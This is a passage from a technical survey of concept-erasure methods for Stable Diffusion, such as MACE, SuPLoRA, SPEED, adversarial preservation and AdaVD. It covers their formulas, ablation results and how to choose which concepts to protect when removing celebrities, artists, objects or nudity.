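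where $S$ lists the tokens of the target's name, $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map of token $i$ in layer $l$ at timestep $t$, and $M$ is the outline. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two patch by patch, so only attention inside the outline counts.

A successful adapter stops "Bill Clinton" from influencing the patches where his face would be. Attention weights add up to one, so other tokens take over the share the name loses. Without the earlier cleaning, some of that attention would go to words that still carry traces of Clinton.

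To spare people who share a name with a target, MACE concentrates this training on the later denoising steps. The probability of choosing timestep $t$ is

$$\xi(t)=\frac1Z\Big(\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_1)\big)-\sigma\big(\gamma(t-t_2)\big)\Big)$$

with $t_1=200$, $t_2=400$ and $\gamma=0.05$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from zero to one, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is a plateau between 200 and 400 with sloping edges. Lu and colleagues expect only a small benefit when the erase list is short or its names don't overlap with others.

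### Merging a hundred adapters

A hundred adapters now modify the same matrices, and the model needs one set of weights. People who combine LoRA adapters often take a weighted average:

$$\hat W=W'+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\,\Delta W_i,\qquad \sum_i\omega_i=1$$

With equal weights and $q=100$ targets, the merged model erased almost every celebrity, including most of those it should have kept, even though each adapter contributed only 1% of its strength. The adapters probably resemble one another, since each learns to stop a famous name from attracting attention to a face. Averaging reduces whatever is specific to one person to a hundredth of its strength but leaves what all the adapters share at full strength, so the merged model suppresses famous names in general.

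MACE avoids this by asking each adapter only about its own target. It passes the embeddings $e_{ij}$ from prompts for target $i$ through adapter $i$, records the outputs and fits a single matrix to all of them:

$$\min_{W^*}\ \sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j}\big\|W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\big\|^2+\lambda_2\sum_j\|W^*p_j-W_0p_j\|^2$$

This is again a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so the last stage of MACE is close to a UCE edit, except that the desired outputs come from trained adapters instead of a replacement concept. It has the same limit of 768 dimensions. A hundred targets with several embeddings each can exceed that limit, and the merged matrix then only approximates what the adapters do separately.

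### The ablation on 100 celebrities

To find out which parts matter, Lu and colleagues erased the same 100 celebrities with incomplete versions of MACE.

| Version | Erased people still recognised | Kept people recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79 |
| Cleaning only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72 |
| Cleaning, adapters, averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66 |
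| Cleaning, adapters, closed-form merging | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21 |
| Full method, with timestep sampling | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78 |

Replacing averaging with closed-form merging nearly doubles the share of kept people whom the detector recognises, but the detector also recognises more of the people meant to be erased. Timestep sampling, a change to the training schedule, then improves both figures. It raises the share of kept people recognised by 23 points, almost as much as the 30 points gained from closed-form merging.

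Every version that trains adapters cleans the prompt first, so the ablation can't show how much the cleaning helps once the adapters are in place. No version combines averaging with timestep sampling, though adapters that disturb the early steps less might also average better.

Lu and colleagues also tried training only the key matrix or only the value matrix. Training the keys for 50 steps left 12.72% of the erased people and 80.54% of the others recognisable. Training the values for 50 steps left 0.77% of the erased people recognisable, but only 38.65% of the others. Five steps of value training gave 12.72% and 80.45%, almost the same as 50 steps of key training.

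The loss function may explain the damage. A layer's attention map depends on its keys but not on its values. Changing the values can reduce attention only indirectly, by altering the half-finished image that later layers use to form their queries. Long training on the values therefore probably lowers the loss by distorting the image. SPEED can edit the values alone without this problem because its formula specifies the new values directly, so the best matrix to edit depends on the objective.

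MACE also performs worse as it erases more concepts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that its harmonic mean falls as the number of erased celebrities rises from 10 to 100, and that this could prevent it from erasing thousands of concepts. Figures in Li and colleagues' comparison with SPEED imply a similar fall, from about 93 to 87. Most of that decline comes from damage to the model's ability to depict the people it should keep.

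### Objects, artists and nudity

MACE's clearest advantage over UCE on single objects is with synonyms. Lu and colleagues erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. After erasure with MACE, CLIP still classified an average of 8.49% of pictures as the erased object when the prompt used its usual name, and 10.53% when the prompt used a synonym. For UCE, the figures were 13.54% and 23.18%. UCE preserved the other nine classes slightly better, at 98.45% compared with 97.35% for MACE.

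Lu and colleagues got these results by tuning the weight on preserving the original matrix separately for each object. The weights ranged from 0.1 for the truck to 1,000 for the airplane, cat and ship. Anyone erasing a new object would have to search for a suitable value, and could expect results like the published average only if that search succeeded.

In a test with 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, MACE lowered the CLIP score for the erased styles from 29.63 to 22.59 and barely changed the score for the kept ones, from 28.90 to 28.58. UCE erased more (21.31) but damaged the kept styles (25.70) and everyday pictures, whose FID rose to 77.72. MACE did far less damage to everyday pictures, but its CLIP score on everyday captions still fell from 31.34 to 29.51, so its images matched ordinary prompts somewhat less closely.

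The artist test is easier than the celebrity test in one respect, because no erased artist shares a first name with a kept one. The celebrity test has such pairs, including Bill Clinton and Bill Murray. The erased artists have names beginning with B or C, from Brent Heighton to Claude Monet, and the kept artists have names beginning with A.

It's also unclear how many of these styles the model could draw before erasure. Lu and colleagues took the names from a database of artists whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 can supposedly imitate. Tu and colleagues left styles out of their benchmark because they found that the model reliably renders only a few famous ones, such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. For most other artists, the result depended on the random starting noise and was usually poor. The erase list also includes the Brothers Grimm, who were writers. A lower CLIP score for such a name may have little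 to do with a visible style.

Lu and colleagues replaced nudity with "a person wearing clothes". MACE reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts from 743 to 111, only slightly fewer than the 123 left after ESD-u. Without armpits, bellies and feet, the count was 362 before the edit, 36 after MACE and 42 after ESD-u. The seven detections of male genitalia that remained after MACE may include false alarms, since Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet makes more mistakes in this category. When they checked ESD's images by hand, they found that it had removed male genitalia completely.

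MACE's nudity edit also reduced the model's ability to follow everyday prompts more than any other method in the comparison. It lowered the CLIP score on those prompts from 31.34 to 29.41, compared with 30.21 for ESD-u. Someone who only needs to remove nudity therefore gains little from MACE over ESD-u.

### Grouping targets under a supertype

Training a separate adapter for every target ignores what the targets have in common. Tu and colleagues noticed that as MACE and similar methods erased more celebrities, the model got worse at drawing an ordinary person. They call "person" the supertype of the celebrities, just as "bird" is the supertype of a jay, a macaw and a bald eagle. Their method, SuPLoRA, trains one adapter per supertype and tries to keep that adapter from affecting the supertype itself.

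The grouping is automatic. CLIP measures how similar the targets are, a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups, and the language model GPT-4o names the supertype of each group. All the targets in a group then train the same adapter. SuPLoRA uses MACE's attention loss and adds ordinary diffusion training outside the target's outline:

$$\mathcal L=\big\|A\odot M\big\|_F^2+\lambda\,\big\|(1-M)\odot\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c)\big)\big\|^2$$

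with $\lambda=0.1$. The second term rewards the model for still predicting the noise correctly in the background, which MACE's loss leaves unsupervised.

To protect the supertype, SuPLoRA fixes the down-projection $D$ before training and changes only the up-projection $U$. Suppose a layer receives the embedding $h$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With learning rate $\alpha$, one step of ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights by

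$$\Delta W=-\alpha\, g\,h^{\top}$$

If $D$ is frozen, the gradient with respect to $U$ is $g\,h^{\top}D^{\top}$, and a step on $U$ changes the combined weights by

$$\Delta U\,D=-\alpha\, g\,h^{\top}D^{\top}D=\Delta W\,D^{\top}D$$

When the rows of $D$ are orthonormal, $D^{\top}D$ is a projection, so every update stays within the few directions they span. SPEED restricts its edit with the same kind of projection, but applies it to a single calculated change instead of to each training step.

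SuPLoRA collects the embeddings of descriptions of the supertype, such as a bird, and finds their main directions with a singular value decomposition. It then chooses rows of $D$ that are perpendicular to those directions. For any embedding $x$ that is a combination of the main directions, $Dx=0$, so the adapter's contribution $UDx$ is also zero, whatever values $U$ takes during training.

This protection covers the word "bird" but not "toucan" or "hummingbird", whose embeddings also point in other directions. It also applies only to each adapter on its own. SuPLoRA merges its adapters by least squares, much as MACE does, and the result is a compromise among all the groups, so the merged matrix may change the supertype's output.

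### Erasing people, objects and nudity together

Most tests erase one kind of concept at a time, but a company might need to remove actors, brands and nudity from the same model. Tu and colleagues built a mixed benchmark that erases 30 celebrities, 30 ImageNet objects and the four nudity words from MACE's test from one model. The model should still be able to generate another 100 celebrities and 100 objects. Before any erasure, classifiers recognised 86.75% of the celebrities and 97.37% of the objects in the model's images.

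| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Nudity detections | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59 | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| ESD-x | 1.7% | 15.4% | 399 | 3.4% | 52.5% |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 163 | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 639 | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 158 | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 121 | 83.4% | 65.0% |

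SuPLoRA kept the most concepts and, among the methods that left the model usable, erased the most objects and nudity. MACE erased 1.25 points more celebrities, but the difference is negligible because, with eight pictures per person, it amounts to three pictures out of 240. Joint fine-tuning on the mixed list made both versions of ESD erase nearly all the celebrities they should have kept.

SuPLoRA, the best method, left the kept celebrities almost as recognisable as before, but accuracy on the kept objects still fell by about a third. Nine of the 30 erased objects are birds, and the kept objects include about ten other birds, such as the toucan, the bittern and the black stork, so erasing similar birds probably caused some of the loss.

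Close relatives of the erased concepts can't account for all of the loss. Tu and colleagues also ran MACE and SuPLoRA on shorter lists of concepts to erase and recorded how many of the objects meant to be kept were preserved.

| Erased | Kept objects, MACE | Kept objects, SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% |
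| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, nudity | 50.6% | 65.0% |

When ten celebrities were added to a list of ten objects to erase, MACE's accuracy on the kept objects fell almost as much as when ten more objects were added, even though celebrities look nothing like accordions or pretzels. Anyone who plans to erase several kinds of concept should test them together, because separate tests, such as one on celebrities alone, would miss this damage. With ten objects, SuPLoRA and MACE perform almost equally, so SuPLoRA is worth using only for longer or mixed lists, where it does better.

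### Which parts of SuPLoRA help

Tu and colleagues compared the frozen, perpendicular down-projection with simpler adapters on the full benchmark.

| Adapter | Kept celebrities | Kept objects | CLIP score for supertypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 79.12% | 56.50% | 25.19 |
| Random down-projection, frozen | 81.12% | 59.87% | 26.08 |
| Perpendicular down-projection, trained | 79.83% | 57.01% | 25.22 |
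| Perpendicular down-projection, frozen | 83.38% | 61.50% | 26.21 |

Freezing the matrix matters more than the choice of directions. A frozen random matrix achieves nearly all of the improvement in the supertype score, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the adapter having less freedom to disturb the model. Starting from the perpendicular directions and then training them gives almost no benefit. Freezing the perpendicular directions works best, but only by about two points on the kept concepts. That gap may not mean much, because the same method kept 65.00% of objects in the main comparison and 61.50% here.

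A second ablation removed the parts of the method one by one. Without grouping, accuracy on the kept concepts stayed between 72% and 73%, but the adapters grew from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes. Then replacing SuPLoRA's adapters with ordinary ones lowered accuracy to 67.8%, and dropping the diffusion loss on the background lowered it to 60.5%. That loss is the least novel part of the method, but it helped accuracy the most. It doesn't depend on supertypes, so someone who already uses MACE could add it without changing anything else.

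Grouping mainly saves space, and only until the adapters are merged into the model's existing matrices. It saves little time, since SuPLoRA took 18 minutes for the whole benchmark and MACE took 20.

The supertype score rose slightly, from 26.09 to 26.51, when Tu and colleagues grouped the celebrities by gender, occupation and skin colour instead of treating them all as "person". A company would have to decide whether this gain justifies classifying people by skin colour.

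Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may erase less effectively when the targets have little in common. Eight of the 30 objects in their benchmark, including the totem pole, the parachute and the car mirror, are alone in their groups, so each still needs its own adapter. The nudity words have no natural supertype, so SuPLoRA uses the empty prompt instead. The celebrities fit the method best because all 30 share one adapter under "person". If a real list of removal requests contained one actor, two logos and a cartoon dog, as it might, there would be very little to group.

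## Choosing which concepts to protect

UCE and SPEED preserve a list of concepts, SuPLoRA preserves a supertype, and MACE preserves a hundred names along with everyday captions. Someone has to choose these concepts based on what the edit erases. A trial edit without protection shows which concepts the erasure damages and therefore which ones need protection.

### What an unprotected edit damages

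Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, measured this damage directly. They erased one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and chose a range of other concepts to test. For each of these, they generated 200 pictures with the original model and 200 with the edited one, using the same starting noise. CLIP then scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The damage to a concept $c$ is the average drop in score:

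$$\delta(c)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\big(S_i^{\text{original}}(c)-S_i^{\text{edited}}(c)\big)$$

Erasing "nudity" damaged "naked", "men", "women" and "person" the most, and hardly affected "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus" but had little effect on "women". A protected set chosen for one of these edits would therefore be almost useless for the other.

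Many earlier methods protect a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or the empty prompt, to try to keep everything else stable too. In both experiments the neutral prompts barely changed. CLIP scores are hard to interpret for an empty prompt, because it gives the picture nothing to match. But Bui and colleagues also compared the two models' outputs directly for the words in CLIP's vocabulary after erasing "nudity". The neutral prompts fell in the middle of the range, and "women" and "men" changed more than many of them. Protecting a neutral prompt therefore mostly protects something that erasure was unlikely to change much.

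Bui and colleagues argue that you can't find the vulnerable concepts by comparing text embeddings, which would avoid generating images. Apart from "naked", the concept closest to "nudity" in their comparison was the empty prompt, whose CLIP score fell the least. "A photo" and "president" were also close to "nudity", but the edit affected them differently. These examples rely on CLIP scores for vague prompts, so they are weak evidence against using text similarity to make a first shortlist.

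### Neutral prompts, everyday captions and handmade lists

A neutral prompt is the easiest thing to protect, and it should stay on the list because the empty prompt contributes to every image through classifier-free guidance. But the concepts related to the erased ones need to be protected too.

Everyday captions cover a wider range of concepts, and MACE, by Lu and colleagues, uses captions from MS-COCO by default. Because the captions don't depend on the erase list, MACE calculates their contribution to the formula in advance and can reuse it for every edit. The captions help the model follow ordinary prompts, but they seldom mention painters or actors, which is presumably why MACE adds a hundred names when it erases celebrities or artists.

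A handmade list can include those neighbours. When Bui and colleagues erased "garbage truck" again, protecting the single word "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting a neutral prompt. When they erased "nudity", protecting "person" worked much better than the neutral prompt. These words are easy to guess, but a handmade list becomes less practical when the erase list has a hundred entries from several categories.

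Part of the work can be automated. For their tests on cartoon characters, Li and colleagues collected fictional characters from Wikipedia's category pages and kept the 1,352 with at least 500,000 page views between 2020 and 2023. This gives good candidates, but popularity doesn't show which characters a particular edit will damage.

### Searching for the worst-hit concept during training

The method of Bui and colleagues, adversarial preservation, repeats the trial edit throughout training. At each step it looks for the concept that the edit has changed most so far, then adjusts the weights to erase the target and restore that concept:

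$$\min_{\theta'}\ \max_{c_a\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}_{c_e\in E}\Big[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c_n)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_\theta(c_a)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is a vocabulary of candidates, $c_n$ is a neutral prompt used as the replacement, and $c_a$ is the "adversarial concept" that the search selects. The first term doesn't contain $c_a$, so the maximisation affects only the second term, which measures how far the model's behaviour on the candidate has moved from the original. AGE, the method from the section on replacement concepts, has nearly the same objective, but its search also picks the replacement.

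Checking every word at every step would take too long, so Bui and colleagues first tried a continuous search, starting from the target's own embedding and following the gradient towards greater damage. The search soon collapsed. When they generated images from the embedding it found, they got a plain background in the target's colours.

They don't explain the collapse, but a likely reason is that the search could move to any point in embedding space, and most points don't correspond to a word. Protecting such a point does little for the prompts people write.

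Their solution restricts the search to real words but keeps it differentiable. It gives each word $i$ in the vocabulary a probability $\pi_i$ and draws a soft choice with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad c_a=\sum_i y_i\,e_i$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, and $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. At a low temperature $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so $c_a$ is close to a real embedding. But the weights still vary smoothly with $\pi$, so gradient steps can raise the probability of the words the edit has damaged most.

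The search takes two such steps before each of the 1,000 training steps. It considers only the 100 words whose embeddings are most similar to the target's, or 50 for nudity, whose erasure requires training more of the network. Bui and colleagues therefore use text similarity to make the shortlist, although they reject it for finding the worst-hit concept.

### Five objects erased together

Bui and colleagues split the ten Imagenette classes into five to erase and five to keep, in four ways. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object. "Top five" also counts pictures where the requested object was among the classifier's five best guesses.

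| Method | Erased objects | Kept objects | Kept objects, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% | 79.9% |

Adversarial preservation erased about as much as Concept Ablation and scored 11 points higher on preserving the other objects. The result for UCE may understate its performance, because Gandikota and colleagues used no protected set in their own object tests, and this run may have done the same.

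The best method here still lost 23 points on objects that have little in common with the erased ones. AGE kept 73.6% in the same test, so choosing protected concepts well solves only part of the problem. During training, images of "garbage truck" and "cassette player" both turned into similar background-like pictures, which Bui and colleagues attribute to the neutral replacement that all the targets share.

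Other tests in the paper raise doubts about why the search helps. When the search took eight steps instead of two, the share of kept objects recognised fell from 63.8% to 54.1%. (These tests used one set-up, so the figures differ from the averages above.) If the benefit came from finding the single worst-hit word, a longer search should have helped. Perhaps the shorter search protects a more varied selection of words over the 1,000 training steps. It would be useful to compare the search with picking a word at random from the same 100 at each step.

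The search can also select words that look odd. For "garbage truck", it moved from "truck" to "title", then "morning", and finally "great". The pictures for these words changed smoothly, which Bui and colleagues take as a sign that the search follows what the model draws rather than particular keywords. But it's hard to see how protecting "great" would help the model keep drawing related concepts such as buses.

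The choice of vocabulary affects how well the model keeps other concepts. The main experiments used the 3,000 most common English words. Switching to CLIP's 49,408-token vocabulary, with nonsensical tokens removed, raised the share of kept objects recognised from 63.8% to 69.2% and weakened erasure by less than a point.

Common words are an especially poor vocabulary for erasing artists. The shortlist for the painter Kelly McKernan included "voice", "between", "emotional" and "blue", but no painters. In the test on artists, adversarial preservation erased styles more strongly than UCE (a CLIP score of 21.57 against 24.47) but also changed the kept styles more (an LPIPS of 0.47 against 0.40). A vocabulary of artists' names would probably work better.

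The shortlist for nudity has a different flaw. It contained "naked", "sex", "sexual" and "breast", so the search could select and protect content that the edit was supposed to remove. Even so, at NudeNet's 0.5 threshold, only 1.70% of pictures showed an exposed body part, compared with 2.36% for ESD. Removing such words from the shortlist would be a quick and sensible precaution.

The body parts that remained after this edit were mostly less sensitive ones, such as feet. Bui and colleagues point out that "person" has a higher CLIP similarity to "feet" (0.57) than to "female breast" (0.49), so protecting "person" would tend to preserve feet more than breasts.

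### Scoring candidates with a formula

Measuring damage from pictures takes a lot of computing. With 200 pictures from each model, testing the 1,734 artistic styles on SPEED's list would take almost 700,000 pictures. Li and colleagues replace the pictures with a calculation. They solve for the edit that erases the targets with no protected set, as TIME does:

$$\Delta W_E=W_0(C_*-C_E)\,C_E^{\top}\big(C_EC_E^{\top}+I\big)^{-1}$$

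They then apply this trial edit to every candidate $c_j$ and record how far its output moves. They call the squared distance the prior shift:

$$s_j=\|\Delta W_E\,c_j\|^2$$

SPEED protects only the candidates whose prior shift is above the average for the list. The edit would hardly change the others even without protection, and protecting them would use up directions needed for the edit.

With only one target $c$ and its replacement $c^*$, the score simplifies to

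$$s_j=\|W_0(c^*-c)\|^2\left(\frac{c^{\top}c_j}{1+c^{\top}c}\right)^2$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how much each embedding overlaps with the target's. For a single target, the prior shift is therefore another measure of text similarity, the kind of shortcut that Bui and colleagues warn against. It correctly measures how far a linear edit moves the key or value, but a large move in a value doesn't always visibly change the picture.

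The score is more informative for long erase lists because the displacements add up. An actor whose name overlaps slightly with fifty targets can have a high score if all fifty displacements point towards "person", or a low one if they cancel out. Comparing the actor with one target at a time would not show this.

### Adding copies of the protected concepts

Filtering leaves gaps in the list, so SPEED fills some of them with slightly altered copies of the remaining embeddings. Random noise would often produce embeddings that the model can only draw as meaningless images. Li and colleagues instead decompose the weight matrix $W_0$ to find the direction in which a change of input affects the output least. They add noise only along that direction:

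$$c_j'=c_j+\epsilon\,\Pi_{\min}$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\Pi_{\min}$ projects it onto the chosen direction. The copies lie elsewhere in embedding space, but the layer treats them almost like the original. SPEED makes ten copies of each concept, filters them by prior shift as well, and adds the survivors to the list. All the noise lies along one direction, so the copies take up at most one extra dimension, however many there are.

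Li and colleagues tested these additions by erasing Van Gogh. The second column gives the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts. Lower is better, and the unedited model scores 28.75. The third column gives the average FID for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio, where lower means less change.

| Version | Van Gogh | Other painters |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space edit with the full list | 27.20 | 50.43 |
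| With the start token and empty prompt fixed | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| With filtering as well | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| With filtering and random copies | 26.30 | 32.62 |
| With filtering and directed copies | 26.29 | 29.35 |

Filtering accounts for about half of the improvement from 50.43 to 29.35. Directed copies account for most of the rest, but ordinary random noise produces more than half as much improvement as they do.

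The benefit of the copies is surprising if they add only one dimension, but SPEED's cut-off may partly explain it. Each copy raises the singular values of the directions it shares with the original. This may push some of those values above the cut-off, so that SPEED protects directions it would otherwise have treated as free.

### When a hundred protected concepts are too few

UCE's published results seem to contradict each other. After erasing 100 artists, Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 15.09 for everyday pictures, while Lu and colleagues measured 77.72. Both teams used 30,000 MS-COCO captions and apparently the same kind of FID, so differences in measurement can't explain a gap this large.

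The obvious difference is the size of the protected set. Gandikota and colleagues protected 900 other artists. Lu and colleagues presumably protected 100 in their artist test, since they note that UCE failed in their celebrity test "while preserving only 100" people.

In another experiment, Gandikota and colleagues varied only the number of protected artists. They erased ten random artists and measured how much the styles of 100 other artists, neither erased nor protected, changed. These styles changed less as the number of protected artists grew, and hardly at all when it reached 500 or more.

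Protecting 500 painters probably also helps an unprotected painter, because much of that painter's embedding is a linear combination of the protected painters' embeddings.

Some of the damage may depend on the ratio of the two lists as well as on the size of the protected set. CLIP's text embeddings seem to have a large component in common. In the similarity scores of Bui and colleagues, even "armpits" and "a photo" reach 0.48. Suppose that each of $n_E$ targets pushes this shared component by the same displacement $d$, and each of $n_P$ protected concepts holds it in place. With equal weights, least squares moves the component by the $x$ that minimises

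$$n_E\|x-d\|^2+n_P\|x\|^2,\qquad\text{which is}\qquad x=\frac{n_E}{n_E+n_P}\,d$$

The shared component moves 10% of the way with 100 targets and 900 protected concepts, and 50% with 100 of each. Everyday prompts also contain this component, so their images would get worse too. This explanation is simplified, because the formula can also use the differences between names, but it fits the published results for UCE fairly well. The last column of the table gives the CLIP score on everyday captions as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

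| Test | Erased | Protected | Predicted shift | CLIP score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, Li and colleagues | 10 | 100 | 9% | 91% |
| Artists, Gandikota and colleagues | 100 | 900 | 10% | 96% |
| Celebrities, Li and colleagues | 50 | 100 | 33% | 51% |
| Artists, Gandikota and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 50% | 67% |
| Artists, Lu and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% | 61% |
| Celebrities, Li and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% | 51% |

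Erasing 500 artists damaged the model even when 500 others were protected. The result was much closer to that of erasing 100 and protecting 100 than to that of erasing 100 and protecting 900. The number of protected concepts that is enough for one erase list may therefore be far too small for another.

The size of the set probably explains much but not all of the gap. UCE's results also differed widely between two runs of the same test with 100 celebrities, probably because the two teams weighted its two sums differently. In the formula above, giving each of 100 protected concepts nine times the weight has the same effect on the shared component as protecting 900. The extra weight doesn't cover any new directions, though, so it should help hold-out artists less than protecting 900 concepts would.

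### When the list leaves no room to edit

A list of protected concepts can also be too long. SPEED's 1,734 styles can fill the whole embedding space, so that any edit would disturb at least one of them. In the Van Gogh test, the full list left more of Van Gogh's style in place and changed the other painters' styles more than the filtered list did.

Li and colleagues varied the filter's threshold to find the best length for the list. When they lowered it and kept more names, erasure got weaker and the other painters changed more. When they raised it, erasure improved, but the other painters again changed more because the list no longer covered enough of them. Setting the threshold at the average worked best. Ten copies per concept preserved the other painters better than one or twenty.

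UCE reaches its limit less abruptly, but a long list of protected concepts still weakens the erasure. With 900 protected artists, the edit moves the component that the targets share only a tenth of the intended distance, so it has to rely on what is distinctive about each name. FID and CLIP scores for everyday captions don't measure whether the erasure succeeded. Of the two celebrity runs, the one that preserved more people also erased far fewer targets, so anyone who lengthens the list or raises its weight should check again that the targets are erased.

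One badly chosen protected concept can do more harm than a hundred irrelevant ones. For example, a synonym of the target can have an embedding so similar to the target's that protecting it leaves a null-space edit barely able to affect the target.

### A procedure

The following steps combine the low-compute scoring from SPEED, the image-based check from Bui and colleagues, and the hold-out test from Gandikota and colleagues. The numbers are starting points from these papers' experiments, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

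1. Collect several hundred to two thousand candidates of the same kinds as the targets, such as other actors for an actor, and add broader terms such as "person". Remove the targets, their synonyms and anything else the model shouldn't draw.
2. Set aside about 100 of these candidates at random as hold-outs, and never protect them.
3. Calculate a trial edit without a protected set, and rank the remaining candidates by prior shift. This takes seconds, even if the final edit will use a training method.
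4. Generate pictures for the top few dozen candidates with the original model and the trial edit. If a candidate has a high score but its pictures look the same, it can come off the list.
5. Protect the candidates that score above the average, together with the start token, the empty prompt and a sample of everyday captions. For a null-space edit, count the independent directions that the list occupies, and leave at least one free direction per target. Captions can use up many directions, so in that case it's better to check them afterwards than to add them all as strict constraints. For UCE, begin with several times as many protected concepts as targets, or give the protected concepts a correspondingly higher weight.
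6. Run the real edit, and test the targets, the protected concepts and the hold-outs separately. If the hold-outs have changed much more than the protected concepts, the list is too narrow and needs more variety. If the targets are still recognisable, look for synonyms on the list first, then shorten it or lower its weight.
7. Repeat the ranking whenever the erase list changes, because each new target can damage concepts that were safe before.

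## Suppressing concepts during generation instead of changing the weights

When concepts are erased by editing the weights, each addition to the erase list requires a new edit and another round of checks. A company that runs the model on its own servers can instead leave the weights alone and suppress the target concept while the model generates each picture. This suits a service whose erase list changes often and whose users care about related concepts. The method in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is intended for online platforms where unwanted concepts appear without warning, so nobody can list them all in advance.

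Suppressing concepts during generation is more flexible than editing the weights. An operator can stop suppressing a concept as soon as the company licenses it, or keep different lists for different customers, without storing several models. The suppression can also depend on the prompt, whereas an edited matrix applies the same change to every prompt. Speed alone is a weak reason to choose this method, since SPEED calculates a weight edit for 100 celebrities in about five seconds.

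The drawback is that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the suppression. If a company's weights leak, people can use them to generate all the target concepts. A weight edit would still be in the leaked copy, though recovery tests show that people can often get around it.

The older methods of this kind change classifier-free guidance. Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt with the target's name, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a separate push away from the target. When Wang and colleagues used SLD to suppress Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell only from 28.51 to 27.84, but pictures of Mickey Mouse changed a lot, with an FID of 48.12 against the original model's pictures. SLD also joins all the targets into one prompt, so the text encoder may cut off the end of a long list.

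### Removing the target from the value vectors

The method of Wang and colleagues, AdaVD, works on the value vectors in each cross-attention layer. It first calculates the value $u$ for the last token of the target's name, such as "gogh" for Van Gogh. Then, at every position $j$ of the prompt except the start token, it subtracts the part of the value $v_j$ that lies along $u$:

$$v_j'=v_j-\rho\,\frac{u^{\top}v_j}{u^{\top}u}\,u$$

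Setting $\rho=1$ removes the target's direction completely. AdaVD needs no replacement concept, because the model generates the image from the rest of the value vector.

If $\rho$ were always 1, this would be the same as multiplying $W_v$ by a fixed matrix, and one could save the result as an ordinary weight edit. It would also cause the same kind of spillover as a weight edit. In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, the target $(1,0)$ would become $(0,0)$, and its neighbours $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ would become $(0,0.6)$ and $(0,0.8)$. The neighbours would lose everything they share with the target and end up pointing in the same direction. In a real model, the shared part might be the general look of a cartoon character or a human face.

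AdaVD avoids most of this damage with a gate, which sets $\rho$ separately for each token according to its similarity to the target:

$$\rho=\frac{2}{1+e^{-100\,(\cos(u,v_j)-0.93)}}$$

The gate acts almost like a switch, rising from 0.09 at a cosine of 0.90 to 1 at 0.93 and 1.91 at 0.96. Wang and colleagues report a cosine of 0.65 between Mickey and Snoopy, which is low enough that AdaVD subtracts practically nothing. A single matrix, such as SPEED's, can leave a few chosen neighbours unchanged, but it can't move the target without also changing some vectors that overlap with it.

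AdaVD does not protect a neighbour that is similar enough to the target to open the gate. Since $\rho$ rises to almost 2, AdaVD reverses the neighbour's component along the target instead of just removing it. For example, a neighbour at $(0.95,0.31)$ would move to $(-0.72,0.31)$.

After AdaVD suppressed Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts was 20.28, and the FID was 5.72 for Mickey and 5.79 for Pikachu. SPM, the least damaging of the other methods in the test, had FIDs of 33.06 and 23.89. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran AdaVD and SPEED on the same task and also found that AdaVD changed Pikachu less (9.14 for AdaVD, 24.54 for SPEED) and weakened Snoopy more.

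To erase several targets at once, AdaVD removes the whole space that their value vectors span, but keeps a separate gate for each target. Pikachu's FID rose only to 6.85 when Wang and colleagues suppressed Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together. They also tried lists of up to 40 characters, celebrities and artists, but they show only example pictures and give no scores. In those pictures, Pooh Bear's hands and mouth changed slightly as the list grew, and Wang and colleagues warn that such small changes can build up. So there is little evidence yet on how AdaVD would handle 100 targets.

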